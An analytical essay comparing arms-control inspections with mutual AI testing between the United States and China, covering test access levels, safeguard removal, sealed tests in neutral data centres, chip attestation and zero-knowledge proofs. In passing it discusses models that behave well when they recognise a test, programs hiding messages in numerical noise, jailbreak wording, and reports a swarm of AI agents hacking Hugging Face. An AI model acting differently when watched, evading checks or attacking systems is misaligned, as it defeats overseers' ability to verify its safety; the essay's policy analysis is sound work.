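In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify this, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night.

During the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, fearing that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth technology and radars, and decided that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

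From 1986 the Americans proposed narrower inspections, with access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the Americans thought they would detect enough. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty ended inspections after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn about the other's bases.

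This is good evidence for the model, because the sensor reduced exposure much more than it reduced detection. Coe and Vaynman also found that the debate over inspections delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled other terms. But Soviet politics was changing at the same time, as Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985 and the leadership concluded that the armed forces were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A leadership that wanted an agreement had a reason to play down the risk, so the case does not show how much the new procedures would have achieved under Gorbachev's predecessors.

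### Iran's suspension of inspections

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement also seemed to fit the theory. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2019 that easy access to those bases might have given the United States useful targeting information. They thought the agreement could work without covering everything.

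Vaynman and Volpe also considered nuclear inspections relatively safe, because they reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But it also expected inspections to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

Inspections did not protect Iran in this way. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in violation of its nuclear obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war in which both Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites. On 2 July Iran's president enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Any future inspection would need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). The Stimson Center's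 *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* adds that the law banned installing new surveillance cameras, admitting inspectors and reporting to the agency.

In November 2026 Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*. The accusation is unproven, but the IAEA does lawfully circulate its confidential reports to member states, including the United States. The Associated Press's *İran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes one such report, which the AP saw on the day of its release. Iran had also written to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to make sure such information was not "disclosed, misused or exploited".

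An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the trade-off. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They cancelled the visit and still do not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency needs the location to verify Iran's declaration, and an air force would need it to bomb the plant.

This case weakens Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that inspections of niche technology carry manageable risks. Information about a nuclear site may reveal little about the rest of a country's defences, but it is very dangerous if the rival intends to destroy that site. Inspecting the same technology was safer in West Germany because it made an attack less likely.

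Iran had other reasons to shut out inspectors. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes when it suspended cooperation. Iran later negotiated a new access arrangement, then moved to suspend it after UN sanctions returned, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That suggests Iran was using access as a bargaining tool as well as protecting its sites. Keeping inspectors out would also help if Iran wanted to move or enrich uranium in secret.

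On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both sides' positions fit the model. The IAEA cannot verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium without access, and Iran has little reason to believe that access would be safe while Washington threatens further strikes.

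### Whether domestic politics matters more

Earlier scholars accepted that fear of spying could obstruct negotiations but thought domestic politics was the main reason arms control failed. Coe and Vaynman reply that the danger of exposure is what makes domestic politics so difficult, because it leads each government to refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other country's hardliners. They add that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest possible cost, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out agreements.

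Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification makes this reply less convincing. As Daley explains, she argues that technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards, but politicians decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but seismology did not determine either number. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

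Opponents of a complete ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the floor depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If Gallagher is right, domestic opponents can raise it further. In the worked example with s at 1, detecting 58 per cent of attempts is enough to deter cheating. A legislature that insisted on 90 per cent would rule out every deal, because the ceiling is 76 per cent. Daley describes how this can become a cycle in which fear of spying leads the host to restrict access, opponents in the monitoring country use the resulting uncertainty to demand more access,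 and those demands increase the host's fear.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that domestic politics may matter most when the technology creates few problems. That fits the American withdrawal from Open Skies, since the treaty had already limited what the cameras could record. Even an Iranian government that wanted to readmit inspectors, by contrast, would have to consider whether their reports might help someone bomb the sites again.

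## What a rival could learn by testing an AI system

The leaders of the United States and China met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but neither government has announced an agreement to test the other's models. The closest they have come is an American statement that officials would compare testing methods. Comparing methods would be a much smaller step, because a government can explain how it tests AI without letting a rival use any of its systems.

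### How far the 2026 talks have gone

The two governments had discussed AI before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that they agreed to a new round of talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that they discussed the idea without formalising it.

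On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during that round of trade negotiations as the first AI dialogue. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold the next AI talks in November.

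The need for such a channel was clear by then, because in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or which incidents it would cover. Each government would report on its own models, so neither would get access to the other's through the channel.

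In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, expected officials to use the November talks to define serious AI risks, settle the rules for reporting incidents and discuss how to involve more countries.

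It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention a meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

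Some industry leaders want more than an exchange of methods. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September to support systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. He suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yet eleven days earlier, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. The day after Amodei's speech, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

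Some former US officials value the talks partly for what Washington can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue gave the United States "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was defending diplomatic talks and no longer speaks for the government, but a Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to ask what an American tester might learn.

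### Confirming a claim or discovering something new

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks for a country that works with a rival on AI safety. The work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival to catch up or pull ahead. It could also expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system.

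They consider work on evaluations harder for rivals to share than research on verification. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, while verification, in their broad use of the term, means confirming any claim about an AI system. Evaluations often depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tooling or extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

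| Risk | Research on verification | Work on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous AI everywhere | Unlikely in most areas | Little direct effect, but developers may treat a difficult test as a target |
| An advantage for the rival | Avoidable if both sides check only what they already know | Elicitation methods can improve the rival's own models |
| Loss of other secrets | Inspectors may learn about chips and data-centre security | Tests of hacking ability may require sensitive knowledge |
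| An opportunity to do damage | A backdoor could let a rival fake compliance | A joint test may expose the model and the testing system to tampering |

Verification and evaluation differ mainly in what the checker needs to find out. If a developer declares that it trained a model on a particular set of documents, a verifier only has to confirm or reject that statement, while an evaluator who asks what the model was trained on has to discover the answer and may learn other things in the process. Bucknall and colleagues compare the verifier's position with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members agreed in advance on what their cameras could record. A similar limit on a test for unknown dangers would also limit which dangers it could find.

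The paper suggests that rivals start with evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, or with research on making tests more reliable. Officials would get some practice in working together, but they would learn little about hacking, weapons or loss of human control, the dangers that make governments want tests.

The rating also applies mainly to joint work on testing methods. Letting a rival test an actual model is riskier, and the added risk depends on the access the tester gets.

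### Testing a model from outside

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the website or software connection that customers use. A tester can use it to measure how the released product behaves, for example how often it refuses to help with a crime. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from a large collection, and the model refuses them all. If the model complied with one such request in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for requests like those in the collection.

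Refusals also hide what a model can do. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. A government tester would meet the same safeguards and could not easily tell whether a model lacked a skill or was refusing to use it.

Even customers can learn a lot from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's output to pick up some of its abilities. In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns". China called the accusation "groundless". Official safety tests through the public interface would add little to the risk of distillation if they mostly produced refusals. Tests of mathematics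 or programming would produce thousands of good answers, which are much better training material than refusals.

Access to an unreleased model lets the tester find dangers before the public can use it. It also shows a rival government what the developer will soon be able to sell or give to its country's armed forces. A few test scores could reveal how large one country's lead is. A developer that knows a rival has solved a problem can also put money into the same problem with more confidence. Such knowledge might calm a government that had overestimated its rival, or alarm one that found it was falling behind and thought it had little time to respond.

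The tester has to know that the model being tested is the one the developer will release or use internally, because a developer with something to hide could supply a weaker version. Catching such a substitution may require access to records or computers, so an agreement that begins with a simple test can soon require a more intrusive inspection.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that block harmful questions or answers. A criminal may find a way around these protections, so a tester who wants to know what a model could help a criminal do needs a version without them. Otherwise the test may measure the strength of the protections and miss a serious ability.

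The unprotected version is also far more useful to a hostile government. A tester could ask it to find flaws in real software and keep the answers. The developer could watch for misuse, but a proper test of hacking ability consists of hacking tasks, and an observer may not notice that one practice target closely resembles a real power company's network.

### Looking inside the model

A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, then behave differently later. This is hard to see in its answers, but testers can look for signs of it in the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They might find, for example, a pattern that appears whenever the model treats a situation as a test. This evidence is uncertain, because researchers cannot reliably translate every pattern into a thought or plan.

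Activations also reveal something about how the developer built the model, including the size of its internal layers. They can help a developer repair a safeguard, but they can also help an attacker break it. A tester who finds the pattern that accompanies refusals has a clue about how to suppress it, and could search for wording that keeps it from appearing.

Access to an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, allows the most thorough test of the model itself. A tester who has the weights can run and modify the model, repeat every experiment in private, remove the safeguards and measure how much extra training it takes to make the model dangerous.

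The developer also loses the most when it hands over the weights. An inspector who visits a missile base may learn how to attack it, but a tester with a copy of the weights has the finished product and can keep using it after the agreement ends. The developer cannot take the copy back and may have no way of knowing how many others exist. For a government trying to preserve a lead in AI, the harm from handing over its best model's weights would outweigh the benefit of most safety tests.

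### Training records and data centres

Training records show which data a developer used to train a model, what behaviour it rewarded and how earlier versions performed. A tester could use them to check whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions, which would make its scores misleading. The records might also show that the developer had rewarded the model for breaking into computers, or had noticed dangerous behaviour and released the model anyway.

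A rival could learn from the same records how to build the system, including which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed and need not be repeated. Unlike a copy of the weights, this knowledge would also help the rival build better models later.

At a data centre, inspectors could check how much computing power a developer has and whether it is training an undeclared model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could also learn details of the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. Those details would help someone planning to steal the weights or sabotage the site.

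Data-centre visits would also involve the dispute over chips, which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described as unresolved after the November summit. Washington does not let China buy the most advanced American AI chips, but Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be standing next to them. American inspectors in China could see how good Chinese chips had become. Bessent offered only an opinion on this in November, when he said that China was "probably many years behind". The inspectors might also find American chips that had reached China illegally. If China refused such a visit, it might be hiding a dangerous model, but it might equally be protecting its chip industry or its suppliers.

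### What the tester gives away

Testing also reveals what the tester knows. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government needs questions that separate useful help from general knowledge. The best questions concern the steps where amateurs usually fail, so a list of them would show which steps are difficult and how much the government's experts know. A hacking test could be equally revealing if it included a software flaw that the tester's intelligence agency had found and kept secret.

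In ordinary testing arrangements, one side has to trust the other with either the test questions or the model's weights. If the developer runs the model, it can usually record everything the tester types. If the tester runs it, the questions stay private but the tester has the weights. Researchers are working on ways around this, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with testing environments that keep the test data private.

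A leak would also spoil the test. A developer that had seen the questions could train its model to answer them harmlessly without removing the underlying ability, so the model would falsely appear safer on the next test.

Elicitation can give away still more, because the methods testers use to bring out what a model can do can also improve the model directly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers found the phrase useful, and some developers later built it into their products. A more advanced method, such as a set of software tools that helps a model plan a long hacking operation, could be much more valuable. If American testers used it on a Chinese model and the Chinese developer recorded the session, the developer could copy the method and have a more capable model the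 next day.

Even a scoring system that looks harmless can help a rival build a dangerous model. A developer trying to make a model better at hacking needs to know whether each new version has improved, and a reliable test of hacking ability can show this. A government that shares such a test to prevent harm may therefore also make that ability easier to develop.

This gives the more advanced testing country a reason to hold back. But if it uses weak questions and simple prompts, it might miss a serious danger and give false reassurance. Comparing general testing practices, as Bessent proposed, avoids most of the problem because officials can leave out the questions and tools that matter most. EconoTimes reported a similar view from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details.

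### When the discovery is itself a weapon

The evidence from an AI test can itself be used as a weapon, whereas an inspector who found a forbidden missile in Iraq had evidence of a violation but no missile to use. If a tester asks a model to break into a copy of a widely used computer system and it succeeds, the tester has a working attack on every real system with the same flaw. If the tester finds wording that defeats a model's safeguards, that wording may work on every copy of the model until the developer fixes the problem.

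Cryptography shows how serious this could be, because it protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications, and a practical attack on a common method could affect almost everyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

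Suppose a Chinese government team had been testing one of the companies' models and had asked it to attack the same cryptographic method. If the model had succeeded, the team would have learned of the weakness as soon as the company did, and restricting access afterwards would not have kept that knowledge from Beijing. American testers of a Chinese model could put China in the same position.

Both countries would have some reason to cooperate on fixing the weakness, since they often rely on the same cryptographic methods. But replacing a method across an economy can take years. A government that learned of the weakness first could move its own secrets to a safer system and read other people's messages in the meantime.

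The tester's government would therefore have to choose between reporting a flaw and exploiting it. Complete records of the test would show the developer what the tester had found, at least if the developer ran the model. But the tester would still remember it, and the records would also show the developer all the tester's questions.

### Tests that need no consent

Governments can already test many foreign models without asking permission. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An American agency can run such a model on its own computers, test it with secret questions and remove its safeguards without the developer seeing any of this. This is the AI equivalent of unilateral monitoring, such as watching a military base by satellite, except that the agency has a complete copy of what it is monitoring.

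The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The center found that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. The center did not need to negotiate access to run these tests. But it is an American agency comparing American products with a competitor's, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt its choice of tests. They might find a joint test more persuasive, even if it revealed less.

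Published weights show what a model can do, but not how the developer trained it or what stronger models the developer has not released. A government worried about a secret military system would learn little about it from the free version of a chatbot.

Mutual testing would also benefit the two countries unequally. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so Chinese testers can examine those models only through whatever public access they can get. For released models, mutual testing would therefore give China more new access than it would give the United States, which would gain mainly if China opened models it had not published. An exchange of equal access would be harder to negotiate because the two governments would be giving up different amounts.

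### Tests between rival companies

Competing companies have tried a modest version of mutual testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so the tests could run properly. Neither company had to hand over its weights or training records.

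This shows that competitors can find problems in each other's products without opening everything to inspection, but it is weaker evidence about rival states. The two companies work under the same legal system, so either could sue the other for misusing its access. They also tested models that customers could already use, and neither had to worry that the other would turn a discovery into an attack on its country.

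Even so, the companies had trouble keeping safety testing apart from competition. The same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for what Anthropic said were violations of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. An engineer can send a model the same programming task to check its safety or to learn what a competing product has to beat, and the model's developer may not be able to tell which.

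## Rules and technical designs that limit what testers take away

Rival governments cannot take each other to court over a misused test, so an agreement to test each other's AI would have to limit what testers can take away. UNMOVIC and the Open Skies Treaty did this with rules about staff, equipment and film. Researchers have designed computer systems that could enforce similar limits on AI tests, although most are still prototypes or proposals.

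### Matching safeguards to abuses

| Abuse | Earlier example | Safeguard | Version for an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product intelligence | Governments debriefed the experts they had lent to UNSCOM | Staff answer only to the inspecting body, and information flows in but not out | A joint body employs the testers; governments supply questions and receive only the result |
| Covert piggybacking | American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays | The host supplies or examines the equipment | Both sides build and inspect the test software and the machines |
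| Exclusive advantage, when one side keeps the findings | The NSA decided which intercepts UNSCOM saw | All parties get the same results | Both governments receive the same answer at the same time |
| Lawful reuse | Russia allegedly used Open Skies photographs to choose targets | Inspectors collect less | The system reports a pass or a fail and erases the rest |

Employing testers directly, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors, makes them less dependent on their governments but cannot stop them from sharing what they learned when they go home. Some proposals would not keep governments at a distance at all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would support the United States' and China's efforts to gather information about each other, because neither trusts the other. This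 might reassure the two governments sooner than an independent inspectorate would, but it could also let them use inspections for their own intelligence gathering, as happened in Iraq.

Under Open Skies, a host could search the visiting aircraft or supply its own. The nearest equivalent for software is to let both sides read the test program before it runs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that rivals develop such programs together or in public, and notes that American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification equipment. It also recommends paying outsiders to find flaws, since even two great powers might miss one.

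A dishonest program could hide a message in its ordinary output. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and software settings, so the program could encode the message in small differences that look like harmless noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a checker who knows the relevant settings can reproduce a model's output exactly, so any altered output fails the check.

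Sharing results does not control how either government uses them, and a promise to limit that use, like the one in Article IX of the Open Skies Treaty, is hard to check. Collecting less is more reliable because a government cannot use information it never had. Most of the technical designs for AI tests limit what testers collect.

### A sealed test in a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rivals would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. A test there could work like this:

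1. Inspectors from both countries check the building and the machines, then monitor them continuously. Nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree.
2. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. A standard calculation turns the weights into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
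3. The testers commit to their secret questions in the same way.
4. Both sides read the program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers.
5. The weights and questions enter the machines in encrypted form. The machines decrypt them in a protected area that neither side can read, and check them against the hashes.
6. The program gives both governments the agreed answer, such as "below the danger level", and erases everything else.

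Both countries would also worry that the host might seize the building during a test. Harack and colleagues suggest that each could keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory.

The protected area in step 5 is a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the computer's owner. Chip companies sell this as confidential computing. It depends on hardware attestation, which lets someone elsewhere confirm what a chip is running. Each chip has its own secret key. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the chip's public key can check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the agreed program's.

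Attestation could also catch a developer that submitted a weak model for testing and then released a stronger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the chips running the released model could sign its hash, which inspectors would compare with the hash recorded during the test. This works only if the developer runs every copy on chips that report what they are doing.

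Anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge its reports. Scher and Thiergart warned that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had not designed its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Chinese officials would also have to trust an American company's design. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

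A possible solution is to put simpler devices outside the AI chips to record hashes of the data passing through the network cables. Both countries could jointly make these devices using older manufacturing methods that are easier to inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a gateway, but so far only as a schematic design.

### Proving a result without showing the model

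A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need to trust the developer's chips. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines it as a way for one party to prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and decides whether to swap them. He shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

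In an AI test, the developer takes Anna's role. It has already committed to its weights, and it proves that a model with those weights gave certain answers to certain questions. The proof covers the arithmetic that leads from the questions to the answers, and the tester can check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

But a proof of this kind protects only the developer's secrets, because the developer runs the model and so sees the questions. It also doesn't show that the questions were good, or that the model answered them as well as it could.

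Producing the proofs takes far more computing than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reported that zkLLM needed 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), while a newer system called FlashProve needed 0.56, partly because it ran on a better chip.

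As a rough example, suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for every token and a test involves a million tokens. On one AI chip, the proofs would take about 16 hours at FlashProve's rate and 35 days at zkLLM's. A test in which the model spends days trying to break into a network could involve a thousand times as many tokens, so it would need many chips or much faster methods.

Some of the fastest methods give up secrecy. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation, but each proof discloses some of the model's weights and internal values. A rival that collected enough of these proofs could learn a good deal about the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a sample of the model's layers. Its largest trial was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

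### Human inspectors under managed access

An automated program can perform only the checks its designers thought of, but a human assessor might notice something odd in a model's answers or training records and look further. For such cases, arms inspectors have long used a compromise called managed access, in which they enter a sensitive place under agreed limits, such as covers over unrelated equipment.

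Harack and colleagues describe a strict version of such limits for AI. Assessors would work inside the neutral data centre and see only what the developer's government had agreed to show them. For each question, they would send out a single bit, either yes or no. The signal could even be a flag that both sides watch from outside the building.

Assessors will remember what they learned in a test even if the machines' memory is erased afterward. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest banning assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work for years at a site with no outside connections. They consider this unworkable in most situations but might keep it for a dispute that could otherwise end an important agreement. Even the ban would be a large change from UNSCOM, whose experts went back to their governments.

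In a milder commercial precedent, Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in closely controlled rooms. Both companies wanted to sell to those governments, but an AI developer would gain no similar reward from showing its model to a rival state.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The closest thing to a working version of the sealed test is the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran standard tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 inside trusted execution environments. The design protects both the model's weights and the test data when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. But anyone can download Llama's weights, so the trial put no valuable secret at risk and gave nobody a strong reason to attack it.

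*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys six kinds of verification. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, devices on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect states could get round all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which need less preparation but have uncertain results.

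| Design | Progress so far | Main thing missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in protected chips | *Attestable Audits* built a prototype | Protection against a state with physical access | 1–4 years from November 2024 (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Re-running a developer's declared work | *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* showed that outputs can match exactly | A place that both sides trust with the weights | 1–5 years from November 2024 (Scher and Thiergart) |
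| Devices on network cables | Schematic designs | Devices that have survived serious attacks | Possibly several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| Checks at a few key data centres, using a neutral site | A proposal | Evidence that the neutral site can be secure | About 1 year in a crash programme; 1–3 years for wider coverage (Harack and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for single runs of large models | Speed on long tests, and secrecy for the questions | No date; Harack and colleagues called them impractical at scale |

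The estimates assume strong political support, which none of these projects has had. Harack and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can build a neutral data centre that is secure enough. The 2026 results have made zero-knowledge proofs more practical than they were when Harack and colleagues assessed them, at least for short tests.

### An imagined test between the United States and China

Suppose the two governments agree that no developer may release a model that can guide an amateur through the hardest parts of making a biological weapon. A Chinese team tests an unreleased American model, and an American team tests a Chinese model in the same way. Each team writes 100 secret questions, and a model fails if it answers 30 or more correctly.

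| Step | What leaks | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The governments agree on the subject and the limit of 30 | How much risk each will accept | Either government, by insisting on a limit its own model will easily meet |
| The American developer commits to its model | That a new model is nearly ready | The developer, by choosing a weaker model |
| Chinese experts write and seal the questions | Nothing while the seal holds | The experts, by asking about something else |
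| Both sides read the test program | The testers' methods of elicitation, if the program contains them | Either side, by planting a flaw |
| The neutral data centre runs the test without the model's safeguards | The length of the run, which is a clue to the model's size | The developer, by hiding abilities; anyone who can tamper with the machines |
| Both governments receive a pass or a fail | Whether the model is over the limit | The testers, by asking for repeated tests with different limits |
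| The machines erase the weights, questions and answers | Whatever the staff remember | Anyone who has made a secret copy |
| The developer releases the model, and its chips report the hash | Where and when the model is running | The developer, by using undeclared chips for another model |

The sealed questions are a weak point because the developer cannot read them. Harack and colleagues describe a tester using them to find out whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the other country's armed forces. One such question among 100 would hardly affect a pass or fail result, but a set made entirely of them would give the tester a useful answer. Assessors from a neutral country could read the questions inside the data centre. That would protect the American developer but require Beijing to trust the assessors with its knowledge of biological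 weapons.

Repeated testing would also weaken the limit on what testers learn. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. A tester who moved the threshold up or down after each result could therefore find the exact score in seven tests. To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the threshold and the number of tests in advance.

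Even a single accurate test result could reveal sensitive information. If the American model failed, Beijing would know that an American company had a system that could help make biological weapons, and might try to steal it. The danger would be greatest during the test, when the building would contain both an advanced model without safeguards and a government's best questions about such weapons. Harack and colleagues cite research that found few, if any, institutions could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable hackers.

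### Why good safeguards may not be enough

Daley argues that better analysis will let rivals learn more from the same data. Routine reports that a laboratory's chips comply with the rules could reveal how often it runs experiments. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. A rival can also store the data and study it later with more powerful AI. Progress in analysis can therefore make the inspected country less willing to share information that once seemed harmless.

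Daley responds with a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The imagined test comes close to this because a single pass-or-fail result gives future analysts little to exploit, whereas continuous records from every large data centre would give them much more. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still "conjecture" whether filterability would hold against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot control what an intelligence agency learns elsewhere.

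A test that reveals very little may not reassure anyone. A model that passes a test on biological weapons could still be dangerous at hacking, and testing for that too would reveal more about the model. Harack and colleagues note that people often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release, so a test can show only the minimum a model can do. Baker and colleagues add that even if a score is perfectly verified, the test may not have measured the real danger.

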